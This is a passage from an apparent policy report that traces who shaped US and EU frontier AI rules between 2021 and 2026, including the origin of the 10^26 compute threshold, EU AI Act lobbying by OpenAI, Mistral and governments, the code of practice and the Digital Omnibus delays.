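The July commitments contain no compute threshold. The clearest evidence of where the order's threshold came from points to RAND, a nonprofit research organisation whose chief executive, Jason Matheny, had worked in Biden's White House. In March 2023 Matheny suggested that the government consider tracking powerful computing hardware, but gave no number (Matheny, 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). On 19 April he told a Senate subcommittee that the government should use the Defense Production Act to make companies report large clusters,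 training runs and models (Matheny, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). His example of a large training run was 10^27 bit operations, and a bit operation is a smaller unit than the operations counted in the order. On 22 June he repeated the reporting proposal before a House committee, this time with a figure of 10^26 operations (Matheny, 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*).

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), published in July, also gave 10^26 as an example of a threshold. Researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among its authors, and Clark was among those who gave feedback. The paper warned that neither the individual authors nor their employers necessarily endorsed every claim. It appeared after Matheny's June testimony, but the group had held a workshop on a draft before publication, so the publication dates don't show who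 used the number first.

Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked in the White House, proposed the figure again six weeks before the order. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, described it as "several times larger than any AI system made before". This suggests the threshold was chosen to exempt every existing model and cover the next generation. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the number arbitrary, and critics in the industry agreed. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of that size, according to ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*

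RAND also helped with the drafting. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny to demand details (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz cited a Politico report that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for section 4. He wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help and that a RAND spokesperson had described it as initial recommendations for some provisions.

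Cruz, a hostile critic of the order, overstated the match when he wrote that it contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. Alstott wanted independent assessments of frontier models, with the option of holding back unsafe ones, and a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems, but Section 4 includes neither. RAND does have a strong claim to the reporting duty, because its proposals came first and named the same statute and threshold figure, and RAND acknowledged a part in the drafting. No AI executive has a comparable claim to the threshold. Altman had discussed one with senators in May but suggested no figure.

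### Whether the companies kept their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text of the eight promises, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. The team searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately, agreeing 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

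The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. The next lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The highest average, 92% for marking AI-made content, is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and received the points automatically.

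A low score means that the researchers found no public proof that a company had kept its promise, which doesn't show that the company broke it. Apart from the promise to publish reports on new models, the companies had not agreed to disclose what they did, and they have good reasons to keep some security measures secret. The order's reporting duty might have given this information to the government, though not to the public. Some promises were also too vague to score reliably. For instance, the companies had agreed to "empower" their trust and safety teams, and the researchers had to decide what would count as doing so.

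### What ended in January 2025, and what remained

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Agencies then no longer had to collect reports on models and clusters or complete the order's other tasks. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* had counted 150 requirements in the order.

The voluntary commitments stayed in place because they did not depend on the order. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. But without the reporting duty, the government could no longer make companies disclose their tests and security measures.

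The AI Safety Institute also survived, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In January 2026, Congress approved up to $10 million to expand it, as well as $55 million for NIST's wider AI research and measurement (Fortune, 2026).

The 10^26 threshold outlasted the duty it was written for. By July 2025 it had become a standard cutoff for extra scrutiny, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), and state legislators had begun to reuse it. Trump's June 2026 order returned to a voluntary approach. It invited developers to give the government access to certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

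### Did the companies write their own rules?

When Biden announced the commitments, a political economist told NPR that established firms can shape such rules to their own benefit (Michigan Public, 2023). The commitments' narrow scope and loose wording fit that view, as do the later scores, which averaged 69% for the first seven signatories and 45% for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises were closer to what the first group already did. If so, the July text partly described the existing practices of the companies that helped prepare it.

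The administration presented the commitments as a step towards law. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes Zients as wanting Congress to "hardwire these actions so they're enduring". The executive order partly supports this account, since it extended some of the promises to companies that had never signed. But it made only the reporting compulsory, and Congress did not write the commitments into law before Trump revoked the order.

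The evidence is consistent with the companies and the government writing the July commitments together, and the government later making a few parts binding. It doesn't support the claim that companies wrote the order. The parts of the order with the most legal force, the threshold and the use of the Defense Production Act, resemble RAND's proposals much more than anything in the commitments.

RAND had ties to Anthropic, one of the signatories. According to Cruz's letter, Matheny was one of five members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, and the foundation Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was a major early investor in Anthropic, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). These ties could have given Anthropic a way to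 influence the order, but they are not evidence that it did. The documents the newspaper obtained concern the hiring of Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser who worked on chip export controls, not the wording of the commitments. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

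## Lobbying over general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about the uses of AI, which put no duties on a company merely for building a general-purpose model. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has a chapter on such models, with its strictest rules for those trained with more than 10^25 operations. Between 2021 and 2024, OpenAI lobbied privately to change the drafts, an open letter called for a pause in training, and two European start-ups, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, campaigned against binding rules on models.

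### From no duties to postponed duties

The Commission sorted AI systems by use. It proposed banning a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and setting strict requirements for a list of high-risk ones, such as running critical infrastructure. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces this design to a white paper of February 2020, in which the Commission judged risk by an application's sector and intended use. Language models did not fit this scheme because they have no single intended use. The same model can draft a poem or sort job applications. The proposal mentioned chatbots only to give them minimal transparency duties, as Fortune (2023) reported.

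National governments in the Council at first made this gap explicit. Under an early draft of Article 52a, placing a general-purpose system on the market did not by itself bring the system under the Act. A company that adapted the system to a regulated purpose would carry the duties instead. In May 2022 France, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, replaced that article with Articles 4a to 4c, according to the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022).

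The new Article 4b applied to any general-purpose system that people might use for a high-risk purpose. The developer had to meet most of the requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, technical documentation and cybersecurity, and help companies that built on the system to comply. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt. Article 4c also exempted larger developers if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses. The exclusion had to be in good faith, and it did not count if the developer had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused".

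Campaigners were pressing for the Act to place duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites a warning from ALLAI, an organisation that promotes responsible AI, that leaving developers out would push the whole burden onto the firms using their systems, and that small businesses might be unable to bear it.

The Council's formal position of December 2022 was weaker than the French draft. Some high-risk requirements would still apply to general-purpose systems, but the Commission would decide how in a later implementing act (a detailed rule made under an existing law), so the content and start date of these duties remained unsettled. The Commission would first have to consult and assess the impact, according to SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

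### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

Three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels in June 2022. According to the Commission's record of the meeting, they were worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. A Commission source said, however, that they didn't explain what good regulation would look like. In September OpenAI sent the Commission and the Council a seven-page white paper. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time article based on documents the Commission released under freedom-of-information rules, made both the meeting and the white paper public in June 2023.

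In the white paper, OpenAI made four main requests and offered replacement wording for two of them:

1. Rewrite the misuse clause in Article 4c. OpenAI believed that it qualified for the exemption, but a developer that studied how people might misuse its system would then have "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse and could lose the exemption. OpenAI argued that this rewarded developers for not looking. It proposed to exempt those that excluded high-risk uses, assessed possible misuse periodically and took reasonable measures against it.
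2. Drop a proposed high-risk category for realistic content. A draft report in the Parliament would have covered systems whose text could pass as authentic human writing, and systems that made convincing fake audio or video of real people. OpenAI said this could make GPT-3 and its image generator DALL·E high-risk in their entirety. It preferred to rely on Article 52, which required companies to disclose that content was artificial.
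3. Allow safety updates without a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the rules. If an update turned out to cause harm, the developer would withdraw it and have it assessed before trying again.
4. Narrow the high-risk categories for education and employment to uses with a "material impact" on a person's opportunities. Software that drafted a job advertisement or an exam question for a human to edit would then fall outside them.

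The text that the Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not include the category for realistic content. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights told Perrigo. OpenAI made its request before the change, and the outcome matches it, including the reliance on disclosure. But because the category was deleted, there is no wording to compare with OpenAI's, and Chander, an outside expert, had not drafted the text. The clause was also broad enough to cover almost any chatbot, so other companies had the same reason to oppose it.

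The request on education and employment also succeeded in substance. Lawmakers added an exemption for systems that have no material effect on human decisions, which Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". Article 6 of the final Act shares a word with the request, exempting certain systems that do not "materially" influence a decision. But "material" is common in legal drafting, and the exemption covers the whole high-risk list, whereas OpenAI had suggested rewriting two entries.

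The final Act includes neither of the other two requests. It has no exclusion for safety updates, and the negotiators dropped the misuse clause along with the duties it qualified. OpenAI also welcomed a proposal to let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list, but the Czech government had made that proposal in July, two months before the white paper.

OpenAI's broader aim was to keep general-purpose systems from being classed as high-risk by default, and Perrigo judged that its lobbying appeared to have succeeded. The outcome is consistent with that judgment, but OpenAI joined the lobbying late and played a fairly small part. Google and Microsoft had already argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk purpose rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. The Commission's original design also placed the duties this way in effect.

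The Council's decision to postpone the duties is even harder to credit to OpenAI, which had not asked for an implementing act. Agence Europe's *Czech Presidency of EU Council specifies European Commission's means of action* reports that governments discussed a Czech draft on 29 September, the same month as the white paper. The provisions on general-purpose systems then stayed the same until December, according to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*. The US government's objections, described in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), cannot have prompted the delay either, because American officials made them in October in response to the September draft. They called the duties very burdensome and sometimes impossible to meet.

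OpenAI told Time that it had sent the paper at the request of EU policymakers, to describe how it deployed systems such as GPT-3 safely and to comment on the draft. Leufer read the paper as a request to "trust us to self-regulate". A spokesperson also said that OpenAI had supported the later decision to create a separate category for foundation models, the Parliament's term for powerful models trained on broad data. If so, OpenAI accepted some duties for model makers while opposing the high-risk label.

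### The pause letter and the Parliament's text

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, days before the Council settled its position. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) says that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. The Parliament could still respond because it had not yet agreed its own text. Its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoş Tudorache, presented rules for general-purpose AI on 14 March 2023.

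The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter eight days later. Besides the six-month pause, it called for independent experts to audit safety protocols and for authorities to track large concentrations of computing power. Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported that by 13 April the Parliament's negotiators were rejecting a moratorium.

On 17 April 2023, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the Act, from five political groups, answered the letter in *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*. They disagreed with its "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" and asked von der Leyen and Biden to convene a global summit. Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging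 tech* reports that Tudorache called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" that the issue needed serious attention.

The members were already drafting the rules they promised. Article 28b of *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain* (2023), a negotiating draft from three days earlier, would require developers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy before release, with independent experts involved. They would also have to document the model, register it in an EU database, and check who their business customers were and how they used it. The article would cover open-source models too, and would require makers of generative AI to disclose their use of copyrighted training data.

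Two provisions in this draft resemble the pause letter, one giving independent experts a role and the other having a new AI Office define and monitor "large training runs". The letter may have prompted them, but the draft revised an earlier version, so they could predate the letter. Other people were applying pressure in the same weeks. *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* (Hendrix, 2023) reported on a group of experts who wanted the Act to cover general-purpose AI, and Euractiv's *AI Act* (2023) attributed the upheaval in the debate to the rise of ChatGPT. In their reply, the members were unusually explicit in crediting the letter with drawing attention to the issue, but the decision to write rules came before the letter, and the pause itself never entered the Act.

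The full Parliament adopted its position on 14 June by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final wording defined a foundation model as one "trained on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks, as quoted in Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. It still required developers to register such models before release, and makers of generative AI to guard against illegal content, according to Pingen.

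A few weeks before that vote, Altman told reporters in London that he had "a lot" of criticisms of the Act and that OpenAI could "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply. This was in May, the same month he asked the US Senate for licensing. He soon said that the company had no plans to leave. The Parliament's committees had approved the foundation-model rules before his remarks, and the full Parliament kept such rules afterwards. The threat had no visible effect on the text, though it may have made some national governments more cautious in later negotiations.

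### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the three governments

When the trilogues began, the Council wanted to regulate general-purpose systems that might have high-risk uses, and the Parliament wanted to regulate the underlying models as well. In early November 2023, Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a draft with duties for foundation models and further duties for the most powerful ones, which it called "high-impact".

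Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should go back to product safety. He compared foundation models to programming languages and said the law should regulate the applications that companies build with them. He said those companies would then demand safe models from their suppliers. Aleph Alpha made a similar case in Germany. Both companies were trying to catch up with much larger American rivals, and their supporters warned that rules on models would make this harder. Mistral also had a well-connected adviser in Cédric O, a former French digital minister.

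In mid-November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper taking a similar position. They wanted the law to cover the uses of AI, while developers of foundation models would regulate themselves through mandatory codes of conduct and publish model cards (short, standard descriptions of their models). At first, there would be no penalties for breaking a code. The three governments still did not support the Spanish approach when ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*.

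Spain had by then written a compromise, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023) of 28 November. Spain described the obligations in it as "very limited". The negotiators had a revised version on 6 December, the day the decisive trilogue opened, in *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). The text changed substantially in eight days:

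| Provision | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for the strictest tier | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Test based on reach | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Removed from the article |
| Model evaluation | Required for every general-purpose model | Required only in the strictest tier |
| Adversarial testing, or red-teaming | No duty to carry it out | Required in the strictest tier |
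| Complying without following a code of practice | Self-regulatory schemes can count as proof | The Commission must approve the developer's alternative |
| Open-source models | A question to governments about an exemption | Exempt from most duties outside the strictest tier |

GPT-4's estimated training compute was between the old and new thresholds, so the strictest tier would now apply to the leading model of the day. Spain had probably taken the old threshold, 10^26, from Biden's executive order, signed four weeks earlier. The 6 December version builds on a compromise by the Commission, whose officials may have supplied the lower number. No AI executive is on record as asking for it. Mistral's only public model at the time was far smaller than GPT-4 and below both thresholds, so Mistral had more to gain from the division into tiers than from the exact figure.

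### Articles 51 to 55

The negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December, and the final Act kept the two tiers. Under Article 51, the upper tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it is equivalent to a model that does. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities. That threshold was still in force in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, although the Commission must amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criteria and may argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

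Article 53 requires developers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from the documentation and information duties if they also publish the weights and details of the architecture and use. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the summary, and the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*. Article 54 requires non-EU developers to appoint a representative in the EU.

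The heaviest duties are in Article 55. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the models against cyberattacks. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers can demonstrate compliance by following a code of practice, and that code was the subject of a separate lobbying campaign.

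### What companies removed and what they failed to stop

The final Act requires much less of most developers than the Parliament's draft of April 2023 did. Only developers of models with systemic risk must reduce risks or report incidents. The Act omits the registration duty, the customer checks and the requirement to involve independent experts. By the definition used here, the negotiators watered these provisions down.

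Mistral and Aleph Alpha wanted that result, and so did three governments, but it is difficult to say who influenced whom. The start-ups' campaign and the governments' opposition became public in the same weeks, so the dates do not show which came first. Mensch made the same argument as the joint paper, that the law should regulate uses and not models, but Google and Microsoft had made it earlier. Spain wrote that its compromise took account of "most recent feedback from the delegations", meaning the national governments, and did not mention companies. The governments also had their own reasons to protect promising domestic firms. There is good evidence that the three governments weakened the text, but only circumstantial evidence that the start-ups persuaded them to try.

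The Act partly adopted self-regulation. Its codes of practice resemble the codes of conduct in the joint paper, and the draft of 28 November accepted "self- or co-regulatory instruments" as proof of compliance, though that phrase was gone by 6 December. The final codes are a way to meet legal duties, whereas the three governments had wanted codes to replace such duties.

Several groups may have influenced the open-source exemption. The Parliament had exempted open-source components in 2023 but not foundation models, according to Open Future's *Joint IMCO LIBE report adopted in committee*, so the exemption for models was a later concession. Mistral published the weights of its models and stood to benefit. Stability AI, a developer of open image generators, had asked in *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* for lighter treatment of independent developers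 and researchers, with robust oversight of models released commercially. The Act instead draws the line by licence and systemic risk, so it only partly matches that request. Academic and volunteer developers had similar interests, and nobody involved in the drafting has publicly credited a particular company.

The upper tier went against Mistral's wishes, since Mensch had opposed binding rules on models of any size. It is less clear that it went against OpenAI's. Article 55 resembles what Altman proposed to the Senate in May, except that it doesn't require a licence. His testimony came before the tier, but the idea of stricter rules for the most powerful models was too widespread by then for the resemblance to be evidence of influence.

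The Act's list of systemic risks is its closest match in wording to a text that companies had endorsed. The draft of 6 December names the same five areas as the White House commitments of July 2023, in the same order. It attributes them to "international approaches", which probably refers to a G7 code of conduct issued in October with a nearly identical list. Recital 110 of the final Act keeps the list. Wording that seven American companies had accepted voluntarily therefore entered EU law, most likely through governments rather than lobbying in Brussels. But a recital only guides interpretation, and the binding duties in Article 55 name none of the five risks.

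## The EU code of practice and the campaign to delay the Act

The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models are short, and much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Thirteen independent experts drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025, while the companies it would apply to lobbied over the drafts. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties by two years. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI by 12 to 16 months but kept the dates for general-purpose models.

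### From short articles to detailed duties

Article 55 doesn't explain how developers should evaluate their models or reduce systemic risks. The longest part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out ten commitments. Each company that signs writes a safety framework that sorts risks into tiers and describes the protections each tier would require. In the framework, the company also estimates when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. Before releasing a model, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds protections and repeats the assessment.

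The code also makes some vague duties precise. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signatories must keep their documentation on a model for at least ten years after its release. Two shorter chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover the wider duties in Article 53.

A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance in another way. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, states that such codes do not grant a "presumption of conformity", under which regulators would assume that a signatory complies. CSET, however, described signing as bringing one. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

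### Who wrote the code, and who had access to them

The AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, chose the 13 chairs and vice-chairs partly for their lack of financial interests. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists all 13. Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Markus Anderljung, a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair of the group on governance. The drafters received 427 submissions before they began, 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second.

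Model developers could also talk to the drafters directly. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) announced a series of workshops for developers because the code was mainly addressed to them. The first was on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The Commission promised to share minutes with the other participants.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, found, based on accounts from people involved, that this promise was not kept. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying. They report that nearly half of the companies on the workshop list were American, fifteen in all. The roughly 350 other organisations submitted written questions through an app, where participants voted on which the AI Office should answer. They could not speak freely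 in these meetings, and civil-society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers, which was true but ignored the developers' private sessions.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. The lead firm, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the code. Euronews (2025) reported that the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions. People who had dealt with the consultants said that the consultants organised meetings and summarised written comments. They may therefore have affected which arguments reached the drafters, but there is no evidence that they wrote any of the code.

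Access became more unequal near the end of the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies had private meetings with the Commission and were the only outsiders to see the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a Commission director. These accounts come from critics, but the Commission's announcement confirms that developers had a separate channel from the start. Determining whether they used it to change the code requires examining the drafts.

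### Three contested provisions

The second draft of the code listed large-scale, illegal discrimination among the systemic risks that every signatory had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked for this assessment to become optional, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained their lobbying papers, found that the two companies used identical wording. The third draft moved discrimination to a list of risks "for potential consideration". Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern", and civil-society groups protested that protection of fundamental rights had become voluntary.

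The final text of July 2025 restored some of what the third draft had removed. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not one of the four, but signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and must draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination.

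The drafters therefore adopted part of the companies' request, and its timing and substance fit the change in the third draft. The drafters also had a legal reason for the change, because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. The papers are good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but weaker evidence that they persuaded the drafters.

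**Copyright.** BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, called the copyright chapter "make or break" in a lobbying paper. Early drafts called for developers to carry out "copyright due diligence" on datasets they obtained from others. Google and Microsoft objected that such measures would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft weakened the duty to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the data, and the final chapter has no separate duty on such datasets.

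Drafters both loosened and tightened the rule on infringing output. The third draft called only for reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of such output, but the final chapter requires proportionate technical safeguards to prevent it. Writers' groups were still dissatisfied because they had wanted developers to list every protected work used in training. Without such a list, authors have little chance of discovering that a company used their books. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the process flawed and said it favoured the AI industry.

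The drafters largely kept the requirement for third-party evaluation. The third draft called for independent outside assessments of risk before release. The final text is somewhat narrower and requires outside evaluators to test the model, in addition to the company's own tests. Evaluators must not depend on the company financially, and the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that they must get adequate access, for example to versions with the fewest safety measures.

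A company can skip the outside tests if it can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if the model is as safe as one already shown to be acceptable. The second exemption allows comparison even with a model released before the code existed, provided the company knows enough about that older model and has no reason to think its risks unacceptable. Even with these exemptions, the provision is stricter than the Act, because the negotiators had dropped the role for independent experts and the code restores it for companies that sign.

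Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, said model developers had "obtained important concessions". The comparison supports his claim on copyright and partly on discrimination, but much less on external evaluation.

### Who signed

About 26 companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, the day before the duties took effect, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). They included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

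OpenAI announced its decision the day after the code came out, in an update to its *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024). It said signing reinforced measures it already had, such as its own safety framework, and called the code workable. Anthropic also said the code matched its existing principles of transparency, safety and accountability. Google signed with reservations. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and the exposure of trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe.

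Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the code's safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. It said other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and that the copyright provisions went too far.

Meta refused to sign any of the code, despite concessions to developers. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *The General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*). He argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had announced its refusal in February, when the text was still months from completion. Nemitz and Oueslati think that officials judged the code's success by whether big companies signed it, which let developers weaken it by threatening not to sign. That is plausible, and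 an anonymous civil-society participant made the same point to Corporate Europe Observatory.

The number of full signatories fell from 28 on a European Commission list in April 2026 to 21 by September. The companies no longer listed were all small. Apple, which was reportedly on the list for the developers' workshops, is not a signatory, and neither are the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba.

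### The request to stop the clock

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Commission published the code, an industry group called the EU AI Champions Initiative released an open letter to von der Leyen. The signatories, who included the heads of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to take effect that August, and those for high-risk systems, due a year later. They also asked the EU to use the time to simplify the rules. Start-up founders and investors made a similar appeal at about the same time.

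Most of the letter's signatories ran companies that use AI rather than build frontier models. Mistral was the main exception, and its position was not entirely consistent. Earlier in the year, Mensch had said in an interview that Europe's main problem was its fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. A few weeks after asking to postpone the duties on models, Mistral signed the code that explains how to meet them.

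A Commission spokesman rejected the request the next day, saying there would be no pause. Later that month, the heads of Siemens and SAP called for a more fundamental revision of the EU's AI and data rules. Siemens's chief executive, Roland Busch, said he had not signed the letter because it did not go far enough. The duties on general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

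On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay some of the Act after all, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act's high-risk rules would start once the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other help were ready, with two backstop dates as the latest they could start. The Parliament and the Council turned the backstops into fixed dates. The Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules had been due to apply.

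| Duties | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
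| Marking AI-made content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking AI-made content, for new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |

By early December 2026, the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the new ban and the marking duty for older systems had taken effect. The main high-risk rules were still a year or more away. The Commission had proposed giving existing systems until 2 February 2027 to mark their content, according to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, but lawmakers shortened that delay by two months in the final law.

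The Omnibus also relaxed a duty on companies, which no longer have to ensure that staff know enough about AI and now only have to support them in learning about it. It gave the AI Office wider powers to inspect and fine companies over systems built on their own general-purpose models. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice and give it general validity across the EU. Nemitz and Oueslati had argued that the Commission could use this power if companies refused to sign the code. The lawmakers' stated reason for removing it was that codes have too little legal effect to need such approval. The change is convenient for Meta, but there is no public evidence that Meta asked for it.

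These amendments simplified the Act much less than the company heads had wanted. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, called the changes more cosmetic than real and wrote that Brussels had only gained time.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

The official explanation for the delay is that technical standards were late. Companies that follow an official EU standard are presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards are the easiest way to comply. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. The first standard appeared only in October 2026. Many national governments were also late in setting up the authorities that would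 enforce the rules.

This explanation accounts for the pattern of delays better than any other. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which depended on the missing standards. It kept the dates for general-purpose models, for which the Commission had not requested standards and already had a code. Companies have a large role in writing the standards. Only 9% of the members of the responsible committee come from civil society, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). This role could have helped companies shape the standards' content, but it is not evidence that they delayed the standards.

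Pressure from the US government poorly explains which rules the EU postponed. Vice-President JD Vance attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and the Trump administration threatened tariffs over EU fines and taxes on American technology companies. In April the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter that called the code too burdensome and urged a pause in applying the Act. But the EU did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models, which matter most to the big American developers. American pressure may have made the Commission more eager to look friendly to business, and may have helped to soften the code.

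Several national governments wanted a delay, and no amendment could pass without the Council's approval. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in June 2025, before the company heads did. On 18 November, Germany and France asked for a 12-month delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission published its proposal the next day, too soon for the joint request to have prompted it, though the two governments may have made their views known earlier. Their support mattered more for getting the proposal through the Council.

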